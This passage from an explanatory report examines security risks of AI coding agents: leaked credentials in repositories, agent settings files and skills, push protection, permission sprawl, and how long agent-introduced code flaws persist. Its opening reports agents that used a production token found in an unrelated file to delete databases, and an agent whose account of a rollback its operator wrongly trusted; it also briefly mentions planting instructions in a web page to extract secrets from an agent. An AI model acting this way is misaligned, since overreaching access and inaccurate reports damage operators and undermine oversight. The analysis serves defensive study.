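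Others hold the operators responsible. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS deletion partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to production. By Crane's account, the agent was working in staging and found the token itself, so nobody knowingly made that decision. But Crane had left a production credential where an agent could read it. In replies to sungkhum's question, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway user said that people would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key "in a random file", while another wanted keys with a narrower scope.

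The Stack criticises Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback instead of reading the manual. Lemkin partly accepts the point and told Fortune that he would now challenge what the agent told him. He had less reason to suspect that his development and live databases were the same, and Replit had given the agent its access to the live database.

Both agents made serious errors, and both operators could have been more careful. But the platforms were the best place to prevent the losses, as with the open databases on Lovable's sites. The deletion of 13 April supports this view because it shows that the same API call was dangerous even when there was no sign of an agent.

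In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from five other incidents involving agents or developers' credentials. Agents usually inherit whatever credentials are in a developer's environment, and many of their safeguards run inside the agent they are supposed to restrain. Ganesan proposes that a separate program hold the keys and ask a person to approve risky actions, on another device if necessary. This would meet Crane's demand for a confirmation step the agent can't complete itself, but Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

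### Why permissions grow and rarely shrink

Broad access is convenient at the start, as it was with the administrator's key on the renewals page. Narrow access tends to widen later because it causes errors. Suppose a developer creates a token that can only manage domains, and a colleague later uses it in a script that also restarts a service. The script fails with an error that identifies the missing permission, so the colleague adds it. A token with full access would have caused no error, and nobody would have been warned that it could also delete the database.

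Removing a permission that nobody needs brings the developer no visible benefit, but if a quarterly report turns out to need it, the report breaks weeks later and the developer gets the blame. According to Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, teams in companies grant broad access at deployment, before anyone knows what a program will need, and seldom reduce it. They also copy old roles that already have too many permissions, because this is faster than writing new ones.

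Measurements suggest that much of the access granted to cloud accounts goes unused. Microsoft (2021) examined risk assessments from more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities (the accounts of people and programs) used less than 5% of their permissions. In a later edition, the *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, identities used only 1% of their permissions. More than 80% of the identities belonging to programs, scripts and machines were inactive, twice the share in 2021.

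These percentages exaggerate how much access companies could safely remove. A permission to restore a backup may go unused for years and still be essential. Cloud providers also divide access into tens of thousands of separate permissions, so one broad role can add many unused ones at once. Microsoft and Sonrai Security also sell security products. The meaning of Sonrai's 92% is unclear, because Sonrai's title refers to all cloud permissions, while the NHI Mgmt Group describes the figure as covering only sensitive ones.

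The share of unused permissions is also a poor guide to the likely damage. One dangerous permission beyond the token's purpose was enough for the PocketOS deletion. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, which comes closer to measuring harm, 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause. This is evidence that wide access contributes to real losses, although it relies on the organisations' own explanations.

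There is less evidence about AI systems in particular. In 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services could use roles with seriously excessive permissions, according to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026). That figure covers cloud services, so it doesn't show how often a coding agent on a developer's computer can reach a token like the one at PocketOS. None of these measurements distinguishes between access left over from prototypes and access that was too wide from the start.

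Excessive access lasts longer when old credentials still work. Datadog (2025) found that 59% of user accounts in Amazon's cloud and 55% of Google Cloud service accounts had an access key more than a year old. In 2026, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reported that 97% of organisations using Microsoft's Azure cloud had kept a default setting that creates long-lived keys for AI services.

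## Passwords and keys found in code repositories

Copying a long-lived cloud key into source code makes it more dangerous, because anyone who obtains the code can then use the account. Developers made this mistake long before coding agents existed. By 2019 an attacker could find files of passwords and keys with a well-chosen Google search. Truffle Security, which makes secret-scanning software, found in its scan *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) that the oldest working credential had been in public code since 2009.

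Agents could make leaks of passwords and keys more common by producing more code or by handling those secrets carelessly. The counts published so far point more to the volume of code than to carelessness.

### How a key travels

Suppose the support manager hands her renewals page to an engineer. Her administrator's key could then reach production like this:

1. She pasted the key into her conversation with the agent so that the first database request would work, and the agent wrote it into a configuration file.
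2. The engineer puts the folder under version control with Git. The first commit saves every file in the folder, including the one with the key.
3. The engineer pushes (uploads) the commits to the company's repository. Anyone who clones the repository gets a full copy with all its history.
4. A build script packs the folder into a container image, a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Servers download the image and start the page from it.
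5. Another script prepares the code that visitors' browsers download. If that code uses the key, every visitor receives it.

Nobody has to make a new mistake after step 1. Agents make that step easy because they often write a placeholder password that lets the program run. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), a proposal for an automatic release check, a vibe coder may replace the placeholder with a real password and leave it in the code.

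Suppose a reviewer notices the key after step 3. The engineer replaces it with an environment variable, a value that the server supplies when the program starts. The file now looks clean, but Git keeps the earlier commits. The command `git log -p` prints every saved change, including deleted lines:

```diff
- adminKey: "the-real-key"
+ adminKey: process.env.ADMIN_KEY
```

The minus sign marks the line that the engineer removed. Anyone with a copy of the repository can still read it.

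Container images have a similar problem. Docker, a common program for building them, stores each image as a stack of layers:

```dockerfile
COPY . /app
RUN rm /app/old-config.js
```

The first instruction copies the whole project into one layer, and the second adds a layer that hides the old configuration file. The running program can't see the file, but anyone who downloads the image can unpack the first layer and read it. Developers can keep the file out of the image by naming it in a list called `.dockerignore`. *VibeGuard* warns that agents create such lists on request but don't update them when the project gains new kinds of files.

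Putting a key in an environment variable may not hide it in browser code. The build tool Vite, for example, copies the value of any variable whose name starts with `VITE_` into the page wherever the code refers to it. Every visitor then receives the key, even though it isn't in the repository. This is harmless for a database key that Supabase intends to be public, but not for an administrator's key.

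Build tools can also publish original source code by accident. They produce source maps, which help with debugging by linking compressed code to the lines a programmer wrote. *VibeGuard* traces a leak of Claude Code's source code to a setting that turned on source maps and a missing line in the list of files to exclude from the published package. The maps included internal database addresses.

### Deleting the line and revoking the key

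In autumn 2025 Truffle Security scanned GitLab and Bitbucket, two competitors of GitHub, and found more than 22,000 working secrets. It notified users and the services that had issued the keys. Six months later, 80.9% of the secrets still worked, according to Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*. Many developers had done nothing, and others had tried a fix that left the key working:

| What the developer did | Share | Why the key still works |
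|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% | Nobody cancelled it |
| Overwrote the file | 33% | Older commits still contain it |
| Removed a secret, then added one again | 5.9% | The new commit exposes a key again |
| Deleted the repository or made it private | 2.3% | Someone may already have copied it |
| Rewrote the project's history | 0.9% | The website still shows the old commit to anyone who has its identifier |

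The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some cases fit more than one row. The figure for overwriting covers only repositories whose secrets still worked, so it leaves out developers who overwrote the file and also rotated the key. The table shows which failed fixes are common, but not how often developers who notice a leak choose a fix that fails.

Revocation works because the service that issued the key checks it on every request. Once the service cancels the key, it refuses every copy, whether in an old commit, a container image or a stranger's notes. Cleaning the repository is still worthwhile but much less urgent.

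Leaked keys need the fastest response on GitHub. Truffle Security planted Amazon keys that raise an alarm when used. In the first hour, strangers or their programs used the key on GitHub 43 times and the one on GitLab twice. Nobody tried the Bitbucket key within 48 hours. The test was small, but it suggests that a developer on GitHub has minutes to react. Truffle Security also built an automatic workflow that revoked a leaked GitHub token 12 seconds after the push.

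Revoking a key also cuts off every legitimate program that uses it, and developers may not know which programs those are. One key may be stored in several places. In late 2025, malware collected secrets from 6,943 computers, more than half of them machines that build and test software automatically. The security company GitGuardian examined the stolen data and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The only person who knows where a prototype's key came from may work in another department. Many people leave the key active, probably because doing so breaks nothing that day.

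### The count for 2025

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest count of new leaks. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and managing secrets, scans public GitHub commits as developers upload them. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in about 1.94 billion commits, 34% more secrets than in 2024.

GitGuardian's software finds some secrets by their format, such as a prefix that a company puts on all its keys. Ordinary passwords have no such format, so the software judges them by how random they look and by the surrounding code. For the types most prone to false alarms, GitGuardian counts a secret only if its first occurrence was valid. A machine-learning filter also removes harmless strings, with a precision of about 99% in the company's own tests. GitGuardian ran the current filter over its data back to 2021, so the growth should not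 come from a change in filtering.

Public commits grew by 42.7% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets in them. The implied rate fell slightly, from about 15.7 secrets per 1,000 commits in 2024 to 14.8 in 2025. The record number of secrets was therefore mainly due to the larger amount of code, and does not mean that developers became less careful. GitGuardian emphasises that secrets have grown faster than the number of developers since 2021, which is also true, but it acknowledges that the number per repository has been stable.

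The mix of leaked keys changed too. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, 81% more than the year before, and leaks of Supabase credentials grew by 992%. The Supabase increase fits the spread of app-building tools that connect to Supabase, but GitGuardian doesn't separate vibe-coded projects from others.

GitGuardian's total doesn't separate experiments from finished products, so it can't show how many keys were left over from prototypes. GitGuardian says keys can leak when developers at consulting firms build prototypes in personal accounts, outside their employer's control, and use real credentials to make them work. Developers linked to 13 such firms leaked 1,834 secrets that GitGuardian rated critical or highly sensitive, but it doesn't say how many came from prototypes.

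### Private code and container images

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories and 32.2% of internal ones. It attributes the difference to teams being less careful when they think outsiders can't see the code, and putting off removing keys until "later". The comparison is rough, because public GitHub includes many small hobby projects that never needed a key. The internal repositories probably belong to GitGuardian's customers, as they did in its *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025). Companies that pay for secret scanning may have more or fewer secrets in their code than other companies.

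Even so, the internal figure matters more for a tool like the renewals page, which an engineer would put in a private repository. The public can't see a key there, but employees and contractors with access can, and so can a thief who gets into one of their accounts. Coding agents that work in the repository may also read it. The agent at PocketOS used a token it found in an unrelated file.

GitGuardian also searched the internet for GitLab servers and container registries that companies ran themselves and had left open to strangers. It found about 80,000 secrets and tested those it could against the services that had issued them. The results varied greatly by type:

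| Credential | Valid in exposed GitLab repositories | Valid in exposed container images |
|---|---|---|
| Source-control tokens | 2% of 930 | 40% of 130 |
| Cloud credentials | 47% of 1,200 | 60% of 800 |
| Data storage credentials | 4% of 3,100 | 32% of 1,000 |
| All secrets found | 12% of 57,000 | 15% of 23,000 |

GitGuardian concludes that a secret is more likely to work the closer it is to production. This is plausible, since an image usually holds a program that someone runs, and a key that no longer worked would break it. A repository also keeps keys from features and experiments abandoned long ago. But the gap between 40% and 2% is the largest in the table and rests on about 52 working tokens in images and 19 in repositories. Across all secrets, the difference was only three percentage points.

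Within weeks of the scan, about 18% of the registries were no longer reachable. In several cases, the keys still worked after the owners closed public access.

### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retests old secrets every year. Of the secrets that worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. One of the report's headings gives the 2026 figure as "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which is too broad because the percentage excludes secrets that did not work when GitGuardian first tested them.

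The share of keys still valid has also declined slowly for later groups. GitGuardian puts it at 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The 2025 figure would be far lower if owners usually responded to a leak within days. The share for the 2022 group fell only about six percentage points in its fourth year, so a key that still works after the first few months will probably keep working for a long time.

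Truffle Security also found many old keys on GitHub, using a different method. It searched 224 million public repositories that other people had collected in August 2025 for training AI models. In July 2026 it tested the credentials it had found, and 543,699 worked. Half of those had been public for at least 784 days, and a tenth for more than 6.3 years. These ages don't show how long a typical leaked key lasts, because Truffle Security could not count the keys that owners had already revoked.

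Truffle Security also argues that leaked credentials are becoming more common per file. It found 3.72 working credentials per million files last edited in 2014, 11.09 for 2023 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. Part of this rise would appear even if developers had leaked keys at a constant rate, because owners have had eleven more years to revoke the keys from 2014 than those from 2025. The collection also contains only the latest version of each project's main branch, so the scan missed keys that someone had deleted from the current files but not revoked.

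### Do Claude Code commits leak twice as often?

GitGuardian's most quoted result about agents is that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret 3.2% of the time in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contained a credential, and SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) repeats this description.

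Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%, so the baseline appears to be the number of secrets per 100 commits, not the share of commits that contain a secret. That share would be lower, because one commit can contain several secrets, for instance when a developer uploads a whole configuration file.

The 3.2% appears to be the same kind of figure. Claude Code contributed to 0.4% of the scanned commits and 0.9% of the leaks, which works out at roughly 33 secrets per 1,000 commits. But this doesn't fit GitGuardian's monthly figures:

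| Period in 2025 | Claude Code commits | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 3.2% | 1.5%, all public commits |
| August, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 commits | About 13, human-only commits |
| December | 13 secrets per 1,000 commits | About 13, human-only commits |

The yearly rate of 3.2% conflicts with the monthly rates, because a yearly average cannot be higher than the highest month, and August's peak was 3.1%. The real gap is larger than 0.1 percentage points because most Claude Code commits came late in the year. The 0.4% share amounts to about 7.8 million commits, 2.16 million of them in December. Even if every other month had matched August's rate, the yearly average would have been about 26 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 2.6%. The yearly and monthly figures must therefore use different definitions or filters, and GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference.

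The monthly figures are more useful because they show a change. At the peak, Claude Code commits had about 2.4 times as many secrets as human ones, but by December 2025 they had about the same number. "Twice as often" is therefore a fair description only of that summer.

Commit size accounts for much of the difference at the peak. From April onward, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so 2.4 times as many secrets per commit is only about 1.2 times as many per line. The rate per commit still matters to a company estimating how many keys will leak, since a reviewer has to find the key among more code, but it is weaker evidence that the agent handles keys worse than a person would.

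GitGuardian links the later improvement to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. However, the rate had peaked in July and August, so the decline may have begun before the release. Smaller commits could also have lowered the rate. GitGuardian contradicts itself on commit size, stating first that Claude Code commits "remain consistently larger" than human ones and then that the two had become similar in size by the end of the year.

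The scan also does not control for other differences between the two groups. GitGuardian recognises Claude Code by a `Co-Authored-By` line in the commit message, which users can switch off, so the human group includes an unknown amount of agent-written code. This could hide part of a real difference. Another bias may exaggerate the difference. More than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 had made their first commit that year, and people tend to add keys when they first connect a new project to outside services. If Claude Code users included more beginners or started more projects, they would have leaked more per commit with any tool.

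GitGuardian has a commercial reason to make the problem look large. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) extends the result for one agent to "AI-assisted code" in general. It is more careful in its blog summary, where it warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and upload. That point is fair for a programmer who reads each change, but less fair for someone like the support manager, who accepted code she could not read.

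### Secrets in agent settings

Agent use has also introduced a new kind of file in which people leave keys. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Users list these connections in a configuration file, and many of the connections need a key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 demonstrably worked. Users were often following instructions, since popular setup guides show a key or a full database password inside the file. Developers who connect a finished product to an agent read the same guides, so the problem isn't limited to experiments.

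Another kind of leak needs only one click. Before Claude Code runs an unfamiliar command, it asks for permission, and the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". As Lakera, an AI security company, explains, Claude Code then saves the exact command in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. If the command includes a password, the file does too:

```json
{ "permissions": { "allow": [
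  "Bash(PGPASSWORD=the-real-password psql -h db.example.com)"
] } }
```

The security company Apiiro published a count of secrets leaked in Claude Code's settings file on 5 November 2026. It examined 104,185 public copies of the file and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them, about 1.1%, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). The secrets included 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service keys, Blanco (2026) reports in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, but a working service key would let a stranger read every table in the database.

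Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in older commits, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents. That brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files, but 1,122 is the number of files.

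The risk grows as people keep approving commands. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with the recent models Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A better model doesn't solve the problem, because the program around the model saves the command. According to IT Post, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic has said the company is considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals.

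The same file can also become public when a developer publishes a package. Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and found the settings file in 428 of them. In 33 cases it held working credentials, according to the bdtechtalks article *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. The developer may check the program carefully but overlook a hidden folder that the agent created.

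The advantage of saving the exact command is that the agent gets permission for nothing else. A wider rule such as `Bash(psql:*)` would contain no password but would let the agent run any command with that database program. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for such wide permissions in 2,660 public projects set up for agents. In 67 of them (2.5%), they found settings that allowed unrestricted commands or broad use of a program that can run other code. They studied what the files permit, not what any agent did, and their sample favours projects that advertise their use of agents. Developers can avoid both saving the password and granting wide permissions by keeping the password in an environment variable and approving an exact command that uses the variable's name in its place.

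Agent skills, which often include code as well as instructions, can also leak keys. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They searched the code for secrets, then ran suspicious skills in a closed environment with fake credentials. They found 520 skills that exposed credentials, of which 83 were designed to steal them and 437 exposed them through carelessness.

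The most common careless fault is debugging code left over from development. Programmers often print a value to the screen to check that their code works, and they published 352 skills that still printed sensitive values. Only the person at the keyboard sees the output of an ordinary script, but an agent reads what a skill prints, so the secret enters the model's context. An attacker might then get it by asking the agent or by planting an instruction in a web page that the agent reads.

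Developers had also written credentials into the code or documentation of 107 skills, some of which printed sensitive values as well. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the hardcoded cases and conclude that coding tools spread insecure habits. To support that conclusion, they would need to know what share of the other skills were made with AI tools. People who publish skills for agents are likely to use agents themselves, so the share could be just as high among skills that leak nothing.

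After Chen and colleagues reported the faults, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases involving hardcoded credentials, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 of other users' forks. A project's owner cannot delete a key from someone else's fork, but can revoke the key so that it no longer works.

### What push protection blocks and misses

GitHub's main defence, push protection, acts at step 3, when a developer tries to upload a commit. If the commit contains a secret that GitHub recognises, GitHub refuses the upload unless the developer chooses to bypass the block. Push protection has been on by default for public repositories since 29 February 2024. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) describes how it covers more than 200 types of token from over 180 providers. In a later post, GitHub says the default has blocked millions of secrets.

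Truffle Security's scan of GitHub supports the claim that push protection helps. It found that the block roughly halved the rate at which recognised credentials reached public code. Many of the keys that still worked, however, were of types that the default settings let through:

| Credential | Working copies found | Blocked by default |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud service account credentials | 69,041 | Yes |
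| MongoDB connection strings | 51,067 | No |
| Google API keys | 33,343 | No |

People connect an experiment to a database by pasting in a connection string, which combines the database's address with a username and password. GitHub treats connection strings as a generic pattern, and an organisation has to turn on detection of generic patterns itself. GitGuardian's 2025 report found that push protection had no effect on leaks of MongoDB and MySQL credentials.

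GitHub deliberately doesn't block uploads that contain Google API keys. Google Maps keys are meant to appear in public web pages, but a stranger who finds a key for the AI model Gemini can use it to run up charges. Both kinds of key start with the same characters, so a scanner that checks only the format can't distinguish them. Blocking them all would stop many harmless uploads, and developers would learn to bypass the warning.

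Of the working credentials in Truffle Security's scan, 51.8% were of types that push protection doesn't block by default. The share among all leaked credentials is probably lower, because GitHub also reports many recognised tokens to the companies that issued them, and some of those companies revoke them. Truffle Security's study of GitLab and Bitbucket found that Amazon keys were about four times as likely to be revoked if they leaked on GitHub as on the other two sites. But GitHub doesn't require the companies to act, which helps explain how an Amazon key from 2009 could still work.

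Protection against leaked keys also takes time to reach new services. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and cites them as an example of this delay. An experiment built with the newest AI service is therefore more likely to use a key that GitHub doesn't yet recognise.

Push protection does nothing about keys that are already public, and it checks only uploads to GitHub, so publishing a package to npm or an image to a container registry doesn't trigger it. By default, it also doesn't cover private repositories, where GitGuardian found secrets far more often. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает* that GitHub added secret scanning to Copilot's command-line tool, developer kit and code review in November 2026. A check in the command-line tool could warn a developer while the agent is still working, before the key enters Git's history.

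## How long flaws in agent-written code remain

A scanner can recognise many leaked keys by their format, but most flaws have no such format. When a team merges agent-written code into an existing product, some flaws get past the reviewer, and other programmers may find and fix them later. Liu and colleagues measured how often flaws introduced by agents disappear.

Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 public repositories. Each repository had at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. They counted a commit only if its metadata named the tool, for instance as co-author. They ran static analysis on the code just before and just after each commit, then checked the latest version of the project for the same issues. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version.

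### Tracing an issue to one commit

Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, has a function that Devin changed in one commit. The result looked like this, slightly shortened:

```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, *, max_urls=None, ...):
    response = await self.async_generate_llms_text(
        url,
        max_urls=max_urls,
        cache=cache,
        ...
    )
```

Nothing defines `cache`, so the program fails whenever it reaches this call. The method links the fault to Devin's commit as follows:

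1. Pylint, a checker for Python code, lists the issues in the file as it stood before the commit.
2. Pylint lists the issues in the file after the commit. The second list includes an undefined variable, `cache`.
3. The researchers' program pairs entries that have the same rule and message at about the same line in both lists. Inserting code moves old issues down the file, and this step stops them from counting as new.
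4. The `cache` entry has no partner and is on a line that the commit changed, so it counts as an issue that Devin introduced.
5. Pylint checks the latest version of the project. The entry is gone, because the maintainer removed the faulty argument after 42 days.

Liu and colleagues checked the JavaScript and TypeScript code with ESLint and used Semgrep to look for security issues in all three languages. They excluded test files, documentation and third-party code copied into a project.

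### What the agents added and removed

The checkers reported 484,366 new issues:

| Type of issue | Number | Share | Commits that added at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability problems | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Errors that can make the program fail | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

The most common maintainability problem, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error at once and can therefore hide a failure. Hidden failures can also affect security, as in one of the 200 live apps that Deng and colleagues audited, where suppressed errors hid the fact that encryption had never worked. The most common security issue, with 8,677 cases, was code that might let outside input decide which file a program opens.

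More than 90% of the commits added no issue that the checkers could detect. The rest added an average of 17.5 issues each, so the totals depend heavily on a minority of commits. The share of commits with an issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but people may use the tools for different work, so these figures don't show which tool writes better code.

Agents also fixed 439,817 maintainability issues, 7,069 more than they added. That difference is under 2%, too small to mean much given the checkers' error rate. They added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The method probably doesn't exaggerate this ratio, because an issue counts as fixed even if the agent just deleted the code around it. But a growing product tends to gain issues whoever writes the code, so the ratio alone can't show that agents do worse than people.

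### One day and more than a year

In Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing documents, a commit by Claude left an unused variable. The maintainer removed it the next day in a commit titled "Fix TypeScript linting error".

In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to a search tool for agents. If the other server never replies, the program can wait forever. The request still had no time limit in the latest version that Liu and colleagues checked, and their data collection ran until March 2026.

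The unused variable was harmless, but the title of the fix suggests that a checker had flagged it. A missing time limit or a missing login causes no trouble during ordinary work. Even an obvious failure can last if few people run the code, which may be why Firecrawl's undefined variable remained for six weeks.

### How much the survival rate shows

Liu and colleagues also grouped the issues by age:

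| Time since the agent added the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The share of issues still present doesn't fall with age, as it should if developers steadily worked through old issues. One explanation is that developers fix an issue within weeks or not at all, but the table can't confirm this because each row contains different issues from different commits. GitGuardian could show a slow decline in working leaked keys because it retested the same keys each year. More than half of the issues here were also less than three months old, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how many remain in the long run.

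An issue counts as resolved when a developer deletes or rewrites the file containing it, even if nobody deliberately fixed it. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows that this could be common. In a large sample of lines from 120 TypeScript projects, about a quarter disappeared when their file was deleted or when an edit removed more than 20 lines from it. Only about a fifth were changed or removed in small local edits, which is how developers usually make deliberate repairs.

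Liu and colleagues also searched every branch of each repository, including side branches where developers keep unfinished work. An issue on a branch that nobody merged would be missing from the latest version, so it would presumably count as resolved even though it never reached the product. They don't say how many such cases there were.

False alarms may push the rate the other way, since nobody has to fix a fault that isn't real. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported issues by hand and confirmed 85.9%, so roughly one in seven was a false alarm. They agreed with the automatic result on whether an issue had survived in 84.8% of cases. Their percentages imply that 48 of the 99 issues had really survived, about twice the overall rate. The sample therefore can't have been typical of the whole collection, possibly because a few commits with many short-lived issues pull the overall rate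 down.

The count of 105,364 surviving issues is more reliable than the percentage, because abandoned branches can't inflate it. It is good evidence that issues introduced by agents accumulate in established projects, but most of them are minor maintainability problems.

The count also misses many of the flaws described earlier. Static analysis can detect a risky line of code, but a page without a login may contain no such line. In one audited app, a TODO stood in place of a password check, and the analysis would probably not have counted it as a security issue.

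### Does human-written code keep its flaws longer?

Liu and colleagues did not compare agents with people, because the human group would have included unmarked agent work. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares likely AI-generated code with matched human code and finds that the security differences depend on the programming language. This finding does not cover how long the flaws last.

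*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) provides a closer comparison. The study covered 648,959 new lines from pull requests (requests to merge a change on GitHub) in 215 projects that had accepted pull requests from both agents and humans. It followed each line until someone changed it or until the end of 2025. Every line had at least five months in which to change.

| Who wrote the lines | Changed, if every pull request counts equally | Changed, if every line counts equally |
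|---|---|---|
| People | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24.1% | 23.3% |
| Devin | 38.0% | 23.6% |

The two columns differ because a few pull requests are enormous. One of them contributed 41.6% of Devin's lines. When each pull request counted equally and lines were compared only within the same project, agent lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of human lines. When each line counted equally, the difference was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues conclude that agent code is not "disposable", meaning developers don't rewrite it sooner than human code.

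This is reassuring about wasted work but less so about flaws, because any flaw in an unchanged line remains. Agent and human code were also changed for similar reasons. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, while tests and security work made up under 4% of each.

The results of such studies depend heavily on what counts as a change. Rahman and colleagues count any edit, even of a single character. Gurov calculates that the median lifespan of a line is 1.3 years if moving or rewriting it counts as its end, but 3.0 years if only deletion counts. A flaw can easily survive an edit to its line, such as the renaming of a variable.

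### Temporary code that programmers labelled

An older study, *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado et al., 2017), measured how long self-admitted technical debt, such as TODO comments, stayed in the code of five open-source projects. Developers removed most of these comments, usually ones they had written themselves, and the median time until removal ranged from about 18 to 172 days.

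*An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) cites much longer averages from the same research, 82 to 613 days, with 74.4% of the comments eventually removed. The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of comments stayed for a very long time. These times exclude comments that nobody had removed yet.

Developers in other projects removed less of this debt. *FIXME* (2022) reports that Potdar and Shihab found removal rates between 26.3% and 63.5% in four projects. *Wait For It* cites an average of more than 1,000 commits before a fix. As noted earlier, many removals were accidental, and *FIXME* reports that developers mentioned the debt in the commit message in only 8% of cases.

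Although the 74.4% is close to the 77.3% of agent issues that had disappeared in Liu and colleagues' study, the two figures measure different things. A TODO records a problem that a programmer knew about, whereas a checker may report one that nobody had noticed. The human comments also had years to disappear, while most of the agent issues had only months.

A fairer comparison would follow TODO comments in agent-written code. *TODO* (Al Mujahid and Imran, 2026) is a starting point. The researchers searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments that mention an AI tool and found 6,540 different ones. In 81 of these, the developer also admitted a shortcoming. One developer kept a function that Copilot had suggested and commented, "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for searching text). In 34 of the 81 comments, developers doubted the AI's code or postponed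 checking it, and in 22 they blamed the AI for a problem.

Postponed testing accounted for 21% of the comments, compared with about 2% in earlier research on human code. The search may explain part of this difference. Developers who write that Copilot produced a function probably do so because they haven't checked it, and those who tested the code have less reason to mention the tool.

Al Mujahid and Imran classified the comments but didn't measure how long they stayed, so their results can't show whether postponed work lasts longer in agent-written code. The comments also come from people who, unlike the support manager, read at least some of the code.

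### Who reviews agent-written changes

A pull request gives another person a chance to find a flaw before it enters the product. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined how often that happens, using more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public repositories in which both agents and people had proposed changes.

More than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human pull requests. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

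These figures suggest that developers stopped treating agent code as an exception. But a change can count as reviewed even if the only person who looked at it was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Averaged across projects over the whole period, participation looked like this:

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
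| Only the author, with or without a bot | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The figure in the first row is higher than the 12% for February 2026 because it includes the early months and weights small and large projects equally. In the second row, the "author" of an agent pull request is the developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this developer could also count as an independent reviewer of the agent's work, in which case agent code would get more independent review than human code.

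The better interpretation depends on the person. An experienced programmer who reads an agent's change line by line does much of a reviewer's job. The support manager would appear in the same row if she glanced at a change and approved it, but her approval would not be evidence of the code's quality.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report much less review. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, 61.4% had no recorded review, and only AI agents had reviewed another 22.7%. People helped review only 15.9%. The data end in mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues describe, and include requests that nobody merged. Duma and colleagues also count an approval without a comment as no review.

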